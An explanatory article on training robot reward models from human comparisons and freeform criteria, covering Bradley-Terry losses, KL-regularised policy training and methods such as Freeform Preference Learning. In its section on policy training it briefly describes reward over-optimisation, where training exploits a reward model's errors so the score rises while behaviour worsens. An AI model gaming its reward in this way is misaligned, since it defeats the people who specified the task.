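# Learning reward models from open-ended human preferences about robot behaviour, and using them in reinforcement learning

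## Open-ended preferences and the parts of the training process

Reinforcement learning from human preferences trains a machine without requiring anyone to define good behaviour in advance. People look at recorded attempts at a task and say which they prefer. A model learns to give attempts numerical scores that predict these preferences, and a training algorithm then changes the machine's behaviour to raise its score. Chatbots are the most familiar use of the technique, but some early work used simulated robots, and researchers now apply it to real robot arms.

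Suppose a robot arm sets a table with two plates, a cup and cutlery. In one attempt, it finishes quickly but drops each plate the last few centimetres. In another, it takes twice as long and lowers the plates gently, but swings the knife towards somebody sitting nearby. Both attempts end with everything in its place, so both would be labelled a "success". People watching the recordings will see a difference, and may well disagree over which attempt was better. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) also uses table setting as an example, and lists the layout of the cutlery, care with fragile plates, the comfort of people nearby and speed among the things a reward should reflect.

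Turning such judgements into robot behaviour takes four stages:

1. People compare recorded attempts and state which is better, and in what respect.
2. Researchers train a reward model to predict these judgements.
3. They train the robot's control model further, so that its behaviour earns higher scores from the reward model.
4. They check whether people also find the new behaviour better, or whether the training has merely exploited the reward model's errors.

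### Rollouts, policies and rewards

A rollout, or trajectory, is one recorded attempt at a task, from the first camera frame to the last. The policy is the model that chooses the robot's actions. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) set out the usual notation for a robot in $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$. At each time step $t$, the policy $\pi$ receives an observation $o_t$, such as a set of camera images, and assigns probabilities to the possible actions $a_t$, written $\pi(a_t \mid o_t)$. The rollout $\tau$ is the resulting sequence of observations and actions. Its probability depends on both the policy and the physical world, since the same motor command may leave a plate flat one time and tilted the next. The notation assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant to the next action, which Amin and colleagues note is a simplification. For example, a cup may be hidden behind a plate.

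A reward is a number that measures how good a step or a whole rollout was. The sum of the rewards over a rollout is its return, and the goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over many rollouts. Engineers often define the reward by hand. Amin and colleagues, for example, trained a robot to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso, using a reward based on whether an attempt succeeded and how long it took. This reward captures much of what the owner wants when the robot assembles a box, but in the dinner table example it would favour the attempt with the falling plates.

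Writing a better formula is hard because it has to work from what the robot's sensors record. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made this point in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* with the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A designer can write a simple approximation, but the robot may then satisfy it without satisfying the person. A reward model replaces the formula. It is a trained model that gives a rollout, or a moment in it, a score meant to predict human judgement.

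### One overall question, a fixed list, or people's own criteria

The simplest way to collect judgements is to ask which of two recordings is better overall. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then showed them pairs of clips. Contractors could choose either clip, call them equally good, or say they couldn't be compared. An overall comparison works well when one factor dominates, such as how fast a simulated robot runs. On the table-setting task, annotators have to weigh speed against care, and the data records only their final judgement, not how they weighed the two.

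A fixed list of categories keeps more of the information. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tried this on written answers to questions. Earlier research had found that people struggle to compare the overall quality of texts that contain a mixture of faults. Workers instead marked three kinds of fault: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passages; wrong or unverifiable facts; and missing information. Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind and added up the three scores with adjustable weights. Workers agreed more often about particular faults than about overall comparisons, and both kinds of annotation took about six minutes per question. The language model trained this way did better on all three kinds of fault than one trained on overall preferences, and changing the weights noticeably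 changed its answers.

That is good evidence for splitting up the judgement, though it comes from text and from a task whose faults the researchers could list beforehand. A list omits any fault its writer did not foresee. If it covers only speed, placement and damage, an annotator who notices the knife pointing at a guest has nowhere to record it, and more labelling with the same list will not add that concern to the reward.

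An open-set preference removes this restriction. The annotator names a criterion in ordinary words and states which rollout is better on it. A criterion is one respect in which people compare two rollouts, such as speed or hygiene; some papers call it an axis. Torne and colleagues collected preferences of this kind when their robot put toast on a plate, but they fixed the criteria in advance for table setting. However, one annotator will write "speed" where another writes "efficient", and training a separate reward model for every phrase is hardly practical.

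### From comparisons to a score

Comparisons are choices, while reinforcement learning needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives it as follows. Every item has a hidden strength $p$, which is a positive number, and the chance that a judge picks item $i$ over item $j$ is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If each strength is written as $e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be any number, positive or negative, then dividing the top and bottom of this fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives

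$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,r_j-r_i}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

The symbol $\sigma$ stands for the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points to about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to predict who will win. Predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the scores to a standard mean and spread before they trained a policy on them.

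To fit a reward model $r_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters, researchers take each comparison between a preferred rollout $\tau^{+}$ and a rejected one $\tau^{-}$ and compute the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(\tau^{+}) - r_\phi(\tau^{-})\big).$$

Training then adjusts $\phi$ to minimise the average loss over all comparisons. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. It is about 0.13 if the preferred rollout scores two points higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the preferred rollout scores two points lower, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. People supply only the choices, and training finds the scores that best account for them. In the common design that Lambert describes, the reward model is a pretrained model with a small extra layer that converts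 its final internal state into a single number.

Human judgements don't fit the formula perfectly, but some of the mismatch is easy to correct. Under the formula, the chance that someone prefers the lower-scoring clip shrinks towards zero as the gap in scores grows, whereas people click the wrong button at a fairly steady rate. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random. They also counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and dropped pairs the contractors could not compare.

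A more serious problem is that each rollout gets only one score. Suppose ten people compare the two table settings. Five choose the first because it was quick, and five choose the second because the arm was gentle with the plates. The scores that best fit these answers are equal, so the reward model cannot distinguish the two rollouts, although all ten people would have agreed, if asked, that the first was quicker and the second gentler. More annotators would not help, because an overall verdict does not record these differences.

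### Training the policy against the score

Post-training is the further training of an already pretrained model. Lambert uses the word for everything that follows the initial large-scale training, including the imitation of good examples; here it means training with a reward. The standard objective is to find the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(\tau)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid o)\big)\big].$$

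The first term is the average score of the rollouts $\tau$ that the policy $\pi$ produces. The second is the KL penalty for departing from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the policy as it was before post-training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ given the same observation $o$, and it is zero when they are identical. It is averaged over the observations that $\pi$ encounters. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference but leaves less room to increase the score.

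That drawback is acceptable because the starting policy already has skills worth keeping, and because the reward model has learned only from the kinds of rollout that people compared. On very different rollouts, its scores may be wrong, and training can end in reward over-optimisation, where the score rises while the behaviour gets worse in a way people care about.

The effect of $\beta$ is easiest to see in the solution to this problem, which Amin and colleagues give as

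$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid o) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid o)\, \exp\!\big(A(o,a)/\beta\big).$$

$A(o,a)$ is the advantage, which is how much better an action turns out than expected from the same situation. Suppose the starting policy uses two ways of putting down a plate equally often, and the gentler one has an advantage one point higher. With $\beta = 10$, the new policy uses the gentler movement only 1.1 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 1$ the ratio is 2.7, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 22,000, so the new policy almost never uses the rougher movement. Because the formula multiplies the starting probabilities, a movement that the starting policy never makes keeps a probability of zero, however highly people would have rated it.

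The same objective is used to train chatbots, but in the usual language setting, as Lambert explains, an episode is one prompt and one answer, and the answer does not determine the next prompt. Robots are harder in this respect because each movement changes what the cameras record next. Small departures from the reference policy can therefore accumulate over hundreds of steps into a rollout unlike any the annotators saw.

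### From short clips to pretrained judges

Roboticists turned to comparisons because other kinds of instruction were too hard to give. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) observed that people find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or rate one numerically, so they asked people to compare two trajectories instead. Their system constructed each pair so that the answer would rule out as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible. In an autonomous-driving test, it found the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose or construct their questions this way.

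In the same year, Christiano and colleagues used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model and ran three processes in parallel. The policy acted and learned from the predicted rewards, people compared clips of its behaviour, and the reward model learned from their answers. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and people typically took three to five seconds to make a comparison. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the tasks they tried in simulated robotics and Atari games, and about an hour was enough for new behaviours such as a backflip. Using short clips reduced the labour but limited what people could judge, since two seconds of video can show that a movement is clumsy without showing whether the table was laid properly.

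Language-model developers adopted the method from 2019, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. In robotics, some researchers tried to replace human labels with pretrained vision-language models. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) use the term more loosely for any model that processes both, which includes CLIP. CLIP converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers that are close together when the picture and caption match. The reward was how close the numbers for the current image were to those for a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". A simulated humanoid learned five of eight postures with a 100% success rate, as judged by a human rater. It succeeded at putting its hands on its hips 64% of the time, and never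 learned to stand on one leg or cross its arms.

This showed that a pretrained model can supply a usable reward from one sentence. But the reward measured whether a posture matched its description, and a still image cannot show whether a movement was hasty or rough. Later researchers have used VLMs that process whole videos of real robots, with mixed results. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models as judges of task progress and found that none excelled across all tasks.

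### Planning models and action models

A VLM can also be part of the robot's policy, where the phrase "post-training a vision-language model" has two easily confused meanings.

In one, the VLM plans. It outputs text, such as the next step of a task or a choice among the robot's existing behaviours, and another system moves the arm. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, from July 2026, describes a current model of this type, which can talk with people and plan multi-step tasks before it hands the movements to a separate action model. Post-training such a planner changes what the robot tries to do.

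In the other, the model being trained controls the movements directly. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM extended to output robot actions. Google DeepMind (2026) offers models of this kind alongside its planner, including one that runs on the robot itself. An early example was *RT-2* (2023), whose developers trained existing VLMs further on robot data and represented each action as text. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) gives a sample output, "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", which the robot's software converts into a movement. The VLA of Amin and colleagues also has a pretrained VLM at its core, but a separate component generates continuous movements by flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into an action. The choice of output affects training because many reinforcement-learning algorithms rely on the probabilities a model assigns to its outputs. A model that writes tokens gives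 a probability for each one, but flow-matching models do not readily provide such probabilities.

The two kinds of post-training also affect different criteria. A planner can learn to put the small plate to the left of the large one, if people find that more formal, or to leave the knife until the guests have moved away. But how gently the plate lands depends on the VLA. The planner could instruct it to move more carefully, but this will have no effect unless the VLA has learned what a careful movement is.

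## Asking people for preferences in their own words

To train either a planner or an action model, researchers first need people to say what they like and dislike about the robot's behaviour. Torne and colleagues call their method for this Freeform Preference Learning (FPL). It collects open-set preferences from annotators on a screen and applies them to a real robot arm.

### Two videos and several questions

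On the toast task, the robot has to move a piece of toast from a tray to a plate. An annotator works through a web page as follows:

1. The annotator writes down the criteria that matter, in free text, such as "hygiene" or "quality of plating".
2. The page shows video recordings of two complete rollouts side by side.
3. For each criterion, the annotator picks the better rollout or marks the two as equivalent.
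4. Each choice becomes one training example, made up of the two rollouts, the wording of the criterion and the winner. The researchers drop the ties.

As with the dinner table, a single overall question about the toast is ambiguous. Suppose the robot picks up the toast with its gripper fingers in one rollout and delivers it to the plate, while in the other it uses the spatula but drops the toast. An overall verdict would depend on how much hygiene matters compared with a successful delivery. With separate criteria, the annotator can easily prefer the spatula rollout on hygiene and the other on plating. Somebody still has to weigh hygiene against delivery, but this can wait until the robot is in use, and the annotator's answers stay valid whatever the decision.

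Dropping ties is a small choice with a cost. Under the half-vote rule of Christiano and colleagues, a tie between two rollouts whose scores differ by $d$ adds the loss

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d),$$

which is smallest at $d = 0$, so the tie pulls the two scores together. If researchers drop the tie, the reward model is free to score two equally hygienic rollouts very differently. The loss of data is also uneven. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which compares ways of collecting experts' aesthetic judgements, reports that some annotators never declared a tie while others did so in up to 25.7% of comparisons. Those with more ties also agreed less with the consensus, which suggests that some people use the tie button to avoid hard decisions.

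### What the annotators wrote

On the toast task, Torne and colleagues collected about 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs of rollouts, or five per pair. The annotators used 41 distinct labels, which fall into six topics. The largest are plating quality with 288 mentions, hygiene with 284 and speed with 283. With only 295 pairs, annotators probably judged nearly every pair on the same few topics and varied mainly in how they worded them. The researchers take the 41 labels as a sign that people naturally judge robots by many criteria, but these counts suggest fewer criteria than the number of labels implies. Free text did spare the researchers from having to guess the topics in advance.

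Torne and colleagues found that annotators made each judgement about 1.85 times as fast as an overall preference, because they watched the two videos once and then answered several questions about them. At five judgements per pair, this implies that each pair takes about 2.7 times as long to annotate as it would with one overall question. The extra time is worthwhile only if five answers about one pair teach the robot at least as much as the overall preferences that could be collected in the same time. Torne and colleagues tested this by collecting 1,492 overall preferences for the toast task, and the policy trained on named criteria still did better.

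The criteria also changed as the robot improved. For a task in which the robot folds a pair of shorts three times, the researchers alternated between training the policy and collecting judgements on its new rollouts. In early rounds, most judgements were about whether each fold happened at all. Once the robot folded reliably, the judgements shifted to wrinkles and the final alignment. Someone listing criteria at the start might have left out wrinkles, since there is little point in asking about them while the robot can't fold.

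However, three of the four real-robot tasks (setting the table, folding shorts and putting a cube in a bowl) used criteria that the researchers had defined beforehand. It is unclear whether this was true of the shorts task, because Torne and colleagues list it among the predefined ones but, in discussing how the criteria changed, write that the annotators came up with their own. Claru, a data vendor, lists 45 criteria for the released recordings (*fold_pants_preferences*), far more than the ten used to train the policy, so the annotators probably had some freedom to choose. Even so, the table and cube results support asking several questions, and only the toast task clearly tests letting people choose the questions.

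### Requests turned into code

FPL needs two rollouts and a judgement of which is better, whereas people more often watch one attempt and say what they want next. In *ROSETTA*, Srivastava, Wang and colleagues built a system for such requests. Annotators from the freelancing site Upwork watched a simulated robot arm and asked for any change they wanted, such as "go slower, that's stressful to watch". A language model interpreted each request using earlier ones and what the robot had just done, because a request such as "no, get it to the center" makes no sense alone, and an earlier request for the robot to start further back may still apply. The system then broke the goal into stages and wrote a reward function in code. The researchers trained policies on up to three versions of the code, and the annotator chose the best result. Over 116 requests, annotators were more satisfied with the new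 behaviour 86% of the time.

The system keeps the request and a program that computes a reward from quantities in the simulator, such as positions and speeds. This works for requests like "slower" or "a quarter-turn", but a request for hygienic toast would need a simulator that tracks which surfaces have touched the food.

A request can also leave out which part of it matters most. One annotator wanted the robot to push a ball to a spot next to a bin, without picking it up. The generated reward set an exact target point, which was hard to reach by pushing, and the policies with high success rates picked the ball up and placed it there. The annotator instead chose a policy that gave the ball a gentle, ineffectual push and never reached the target. Srivastava and colleagues concluded that the pushing mattered more to this person than the position, which the wording had not made clear. If the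 annotator had compared the two policies on "pushes the ball" and "ends up next to the bin", the data would have shown that each policy met one wish and failed the other, but not which wish mattered more.

Some requests apply only in certain circumstances. For example, someone may want a robot to keep its distance in a crowded kitchen but not in an empty corridor. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile robot system that stores each request as a readable rule, together with the room type, lighting, nearby objects and whether people are present. Users can inspect and change the rules. A language model then translates the rules that apply into weights on a fixed set of objectives, including speed and distance from people. FPL's labels record circumstances only if the annotator writes them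 into the criterion. However, a request about anything outside the fixed objectives, such as noise, cannot change how the mobile robot moves.

### Remarks about one rollout

Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* that a plain comparison doesn't let people explain their reasons. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) replaced the comparison with written feedback. The person watches one rollout and types how it should change, for example "move farther from the stove".

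To use such a remark, the system must first learn what it means in terms of movement. The researchers pair up rollouts $A$ and $B$ and attach a sentence $l$ that describes how $B$ differs from $A$. They train one network to turn each rollout into a vector $\phi$ and another to turn the sentence into a vector $\psi_l$, using the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(\psi_l^{\top}(\phi_B - \phi_A)\big).$$

This loss is small when the sentence's vector points in the same direction as the change from $A$ to $B$. The sentences only describe differences, so "move faster" can be the right label for a pair even if the eventual user wants a slow robot.

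When a user then watches a rollout with vector $\phi$ and types the remark $l$, the sum $\phi + \psi_l$ stands for an imaginary rollout with the requested change. The remark becomes an ordinary Bradley-Terry comparison that the imaginary rollout wins:

$$P(\text{changed} \succ \text{shown}) = \sigma\big(r(\phi + \psi_l) - r(\phi)\big).$$

Yang and colleagues also compare the person's remark with others they could have typed. They assume that the requested change is worth more than the change any other remark $l'$ would have brought, so they train the reward model to score $\phi + \psi_l$ above $\phi + \psi_{l'}$. In simulation, using both kinds of comparison worked better than using either alone.

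Ten people tried the method on a real robot arm that had to take a spoon from a hook above a pan on a stove. Typing remarks took 11.3% less time per query than comparing pairs and led to ratings 23.9% higher on average. Nine of the ten found typing remarks time-efficient, while only one found comparisons time-efficient. But more people found comparisons convenient (eight, versus six for remarks), perhaps because clicking takes less thought than composing a sentence.

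This is encouraging, but it is little evidence about open-ended preferences, because the instructions told participants to avoid the pan and mentioned that they could adjust the speed. The researchers had also recorded rollouts that varied in these respects and in how well the arm picked up the spoon. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model is limited to feedback about objects that appeared in this earlier training. A model trained without cups, for example, has no good way to interpret "slower near the cup".

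### Choices and rankings

People don't always know what they want before they have seen what a robot can do, so in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (CLEA), Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) recorded what people chose to try. In their study, 25 participants designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helps people find things in a room. For each signal, such as one showing that Kuri was searching, they picked a video for its screen, a sound and a head movement. The interface offered up to a hundred options at a time, and participants could test any of them on the robot.

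The system recorded the options that a participant tested as explored and the rest as ignored. A network then learned to describe each option with a few numbers, so that two options from the same group had closer numbers than two from different groups. In a second study with 42 other people, eliciting preferences with these descriptions worked better and took fewer interactions than with descriptions learned without any human data. The training data came from customising the robot, which participants wanted to do anyway, so they didn't have to do any separate labelling.

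The drawback is that the data don't include people's reasons for testing or ignoring an option. Someone may test a strange noise out of curiosity and hate it, or ignore a good one because it is at the bottom of the page. The method learns which differences people notice, but Dennler and colleagues still had to ask for rankings to find out what each person preferred. They also assume that every option already does its job. This is reasonable for a beep that means "searching", but less so for handling toast, which robots often drop.

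For other behaviours, people can recognise what they want but lack the words. Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025) observe in *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (LGPL) that few people could tell a four-legged robot's trotting gait from a pacing one. In their method, the user describes the general idea, such as a "happy" walk. A language model proposes several versions, and the user watches and ranks them. The system then finds the settings that best explain the ranking. Users preferred the resulting behaviour to that of competing methods 76% of the time.

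In a simulated test, an expert chose target settings for five moods, and a simulated user ranked candidates against those targets. The mean squared error was 0.821 when the language model picked the settings alone, 0.455 when the user ranked random candidates, and 0.223 when the user ranked the language model's suggestions. The language model's suggestions narrowed the search, but ranking random candidates gave most of the improvement over the language model alone.

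Clark and colleagues record only the ranking and fit five numbers to it: speed, the tilt of the body, and one number for each of three gaits. They use the description only to produce candidates. If the user dislikes how close the robot comes, the ranking may reflect this, but the system can only attribute it to one of the five numbers.

### What to show the annotator

Torne and colleagues show whole rollouts rather than the short clips used by Christiano and colleagues, because two clips may come from different stages of a task, and it is hard to say whether reaching for a fork is better than putting down a cup. Whole rollouts take longer to watch. The released recordings average about 20 seconds for toast and just over a minute for shorts, based on the totals in Claru's listing and its companion, *plate_toast_preferences*. A judgement on a minute of video also doesn't identify the moment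 that decided it.

Clark and colleagues get more data from whole rollouts by assuming that someone who prefers one rollout to another also prefers any segment of it to any segment of the other. If a rollout has $T$ time steps and a segment has $k$, one judgement yields about $(T-k)^2$ comparisons, which is 6,400 for $T = 100$ and $k = 20$. The assumption is plausible for a walking robot, which repeats the same movement. At the dinner table it would often be false, because the rollout that is gentler overall may still contain the worst single drop. The predefined criteria for shorts are a better compromise, because annotators watched the whole rollout but judged the first, second and third folds separately, so each answer applies to a specific part of the video.

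The choice of pairs matters too. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving through Interaction* that people give noisy answers when behaviours look alike. Their algorithm generates many candidates near its current estimate of what the person likes, sorts them into clusters and shows the centre of each, so that the options are good but visibly different. It avoids choosing options purely for how informative the answers would be, because these are often poor behaviours and users then see no progress. Noisy answers are also likely to be a problem in FPL as the policy improves and its rollouts become more alike.

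### Merging people's wording

FPL's reward model takes the criterion as text, so researchers can train it without merging synonyms such as "speed" and "fast". The policy, however, needs a short list of criteria. Torne and colleagues suggest choosing representative phrases by hand or having a program summarise the labels and remove synonyms. The final list for toast is speed, smoothness, destroying the toast, hygiene and quality of plating.

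Merging labels can erase real differences. One annotator may use "hygiene" for fingers touching the toast and another for crumbs on the table. It can also be unclear whether more or less of what a label describes is better. The toast labels include "jerky motion", and an annotator asked to pick the better rollout might pick the jerkier one by mistake. "Speed" has a similar problem, since someone nervous around robots may sincerely prefer the slower rollout. Asking annotators to phrase each criterion as something desirable, such as "moves smoothly", would prevent many of these mistakes. Storing the original wording with each judgement would also make it possible to undo a bad merger.

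### Who answers, and how far they agree

Torne and colleagues don't state how many people annotated their rollouts. According to their note on contributions, three of the authors did work that included collecting preferences, so some of the labels may come from people who built the system. Such annotators know what the robot finds difficult and what the method needs. A kitchen's owner might name other things and express them less neatly. The freelancers hired by Srivastava and colleagues are therefore a harder test.

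The paper also doesn't report how often two annotators agreed about a named criterion. In other studies, agreement varies. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports agreement of 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, when people compared the overall quality of two texts. Judgements about robots can be much more consistent. In *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), annotators labelled robot failures from a fixed vocabulary and agreed 92.5% of the time. Broader questions can also produce high agreement. Ten experts in *Eval-Actions* (2026) gave robot rollouts a single score from 1 to 10 and ranked them very similarly, with an average correlation of 0.91 between one expert and the rest. Shared expertise may therefore matter as much as the form of the question, and annotators who are asked to name their own criteria are given neither a common vocabulary nor a common scale.

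Comparisons at least avoid differences in how people use a scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, some annotators gave the highest or lowest possible score to 10% of items, and others did so for 81%. The same study found that people agreed more closely when they compared items in pairs.

People may disagree about a named criterion because someone made a mistake or because their tastes differ, and the two cases need different treatment. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of personal preferences about robot actions, tells them apart by asking the same person again. If someone's answers change, those answers are noisy. If two people each give the same answers twice but disagree with each other, they want different behaviour, and averaging their answers may produce behaviour that neither likes.

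Researchers can check whether one annotator was consistently stricter than the others only if they record who gave each answer. For *VABench* (2026), three annotators judged robot episodes on nine criteria, but the stored data contains only how many of the three said yes, so the researchers could not check this. They could still compare voting rules, and found that requiring a yes from one annotator, a majority or all three changed a system's average result by at most 6.25 points.

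### Criteria that nobody names

Comparing two rollouts draws attention to their differences, so annotators tend to miss faults that both share. If the robot points the knife at a guest both times, the annotator has no reason to prefer either. Even an annotator who notices and writes "knife direction" would have to mark the rollouts as equivalent, and FPL would then drop the label. A remark about a single rollout, such as "keep the knife pointed away from people", would at least record the concern, so it would help to also give annotators a space for complaints about both videos.

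It is also easy to misread what people leave unsaid. Yang and colleagues treat the change a user requests as more valuable than every change the user didn't request. That is sensible if the user noticed everything and chose the most important change. But if someone overlooks the pan and types "move faster", the reward model learns that speed matters more than keeping clear of the pan.

Collecting preferences again after each round of training helps catch faults that larger failures had hidden, such as the wrinkles in the shorts. It does not help with events that are rare or outside the camera's view, and the policy may already have practised the bad behaviour by the time a new criterion appears. A sensible precaution is to ask a few standing questions about injury, damage and contamination alongside the free text. People who will live with the robot could also watch some of the recordings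 before training starts, since a guest at the table is more likely than an engineer to object to the knife.

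## Training a reward model that takes the criterion as text

An ordinary reward model has no input for the criterion that an FPL annotator names. If an annotator prefers the first rollout on speed and the second on hygiene, the two answers contradict each other as training labels for that model. Torne and colleagues therefore make the wording of the criterion an input. Their model computes a score $r_\phi(\tau \mid l)$ for rollout $\tau$ on criterion $l$, so the same rollout can score high on speed and low on hygiene.

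### One loss term per judgement

Suppose an annotator has judged a pair of rollouts on $K$ criteria. The loss for that pair is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(\tau_k^{+} \mid l_k) - r_\phi(\tau_k^{-} \mid l_k)\big),$$

where $\tau_k^{+}$ is the rollout that won on criterion $l_k$ and $\tau_k^{-}$ is the one that lost. Each term is an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and the winner can change from one term to the next. The number of criteria can also vary between pairs. Because the terms are added, a pair with six judgements has more influence on the model than a pair with one, and a criterion that annotators rarely mention has little influence.

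Take the two table settings from the beginning: a quick rollout that drops the plates, and a slow one that lowers them gently. The annotator prefers the first on speed and the second on care. Suppose the model currently gives these scores:

| Criterion | Quick rollout | Gentle rollout | Annotator's choice | Probability the model gives to that choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.5 | −0.5 | Quick | $\sigma(2.0) = 0.88$ | 0.13 |
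| Care | −1.0 | 0.5 | Gentle | $\sigma(1.5) = 0.82$ | 0.20 |

The total loss is 0.33, compared with 1.39 for a model that gives both rollouts equal scores. The model has therefore learned something about both criteria, even though the preferred rollout differs between them.

Now suppose the annotators answer only which rollout is better overall, and a share $q$ of them choose the quick one. If $d$ is the quick rollout's score minus the gentle one's, the average loss per answer is

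$$-q \log \sigma(d) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-d).$$

Its derivative with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - q$, so the loss is smallest when $\sigma(d) = q$, or $d = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. If the annotators split evenly, the best difference is zero and the loss is 0.69 per answer, the same as for guessing. If 70% of them prefer the quick rollout, the best difference is 0.85. But two equally gentle rollouts, one slightly faster, could produce the same number.

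In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the criterion an annotator has in mind. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on data with hidden context ranks items by their Borda count, which is the average chance that an item wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair is compared equally often.

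Ranking by Borda count can reverse the order of two rollouts when a third is added, even if nobody changes their mind about the first two. Suppose 60% of overall answers depend on speed and 40% on care. With only the two rollouts above, the quick one scores higher. Now suppose there is a third rollout, slower than both and between them on care. The quick rollout wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. The gentle one wins 40% against the quick one and 100% against the third, an average of 70%, so it now scores higher. Separate scores for speed and care would each keep the first two rollouts in the same order with or without the third.

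Naming the criterion removes this problem only if people mean the same thing by the name. Otherwise, the model similarly averages over the different meanings of a word like "hygiene". Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the model to predict a range of possible scores for each item. A wide range can indicate that people's answers conflict, but not what they disagree about.

### From video frames to a score

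A photograph of toast on a plate doesn't show whether the robot used the spatula or its fingers. The reward model therefore has to take account of what happened earlier. Torne and colleagues define the score of a rollout with observations $o_1, \dots, o_T$ as

$$r_\phi(\tau \mid l) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_\phi(o_{1:t}, l),$$

where $o_{1:t}$ is the prefix of the video that ends at moment $t$. The network $g_\phi$ gives each prefix a score, and the rollout's score is the sum.

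For the real robot, $g_\phi$ is built on Qwen 3.5 VL 4B, a pretrained VLM with about four billion parameters. It computes a score as follows:

1. The input begins with the question "What is the score for hygiene?", or whichever criterion applies.
2. The images follow in order of time, with one from the camera on the robot's wrist and one from a fixed camera for each moment.
3. A causal mask limits each position in the sequence to the question and to the images up to that point. The model can therefore process the whole video once and still produce a separate result for every prefix.
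4. After the second image of each moment, a single linear layer converts the model's internal state into a number.
5. The sum of these numbers is the rollout's score on hygiene.

The researchers freeze the vision encoder, the part that turns images into vectors, and train all the other weights. They save versions of the model during the first 500 passes through the data and keep the one with the highest validation accuracy, which is how often the model agrees with judgements left out of training.

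These choices limit which criteria the model can learn. The images are only 128 by 128 pixels, and if the frozen encoder doesn't detect a crumb at that resolution, later layers can't recover it. The model also receives a sequence of only 20 moments, spaced 20 time steps apart for toast and 60 for shorts. Given the length of the recordings, that is roughly one per second for toast and one every few seconds for shorts, so the model could miss a finger brushing the toast between two moments.

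Because the scores are added, a longer video also contributes more terms. This helps when the criterion is speed, since a score of −1 at every moment is enough to rank rollouts by duration. For hygiene or plating, the model has to learn that length alone doesn't matter.

Plotting the prefix scores over time also shows which moments the model rewards. In a sample table-setting rollout, Torne and colleagues found that the scores for each criterion changed around the relevant event, such as the placing of the cup. A model trained on overall preferences instead produced a large spike near the end, when no major step was being completed. The difference is plausible, because a phrase like "quality of placement of cup" indicates which part of the video matters. However, the loss depends only on the total, so training doesn't force the model to assign credit at the right moment, and one rollout isn't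 enough to tell how often it does so.

### One model or one per criterion

If each label had its own reward model, synonyms would split the judgements between models and leave each with very little data. In the toast data of Torne and colleagues, the 41 labels have an average of 36 judgements each. A shared model can use judgements labelled "fast" when it scores "speed", because the pretrained VLM represents the two words similarly. Judgements on one criterion may also help the model score related ones, since smooth and careful movements often look alike.

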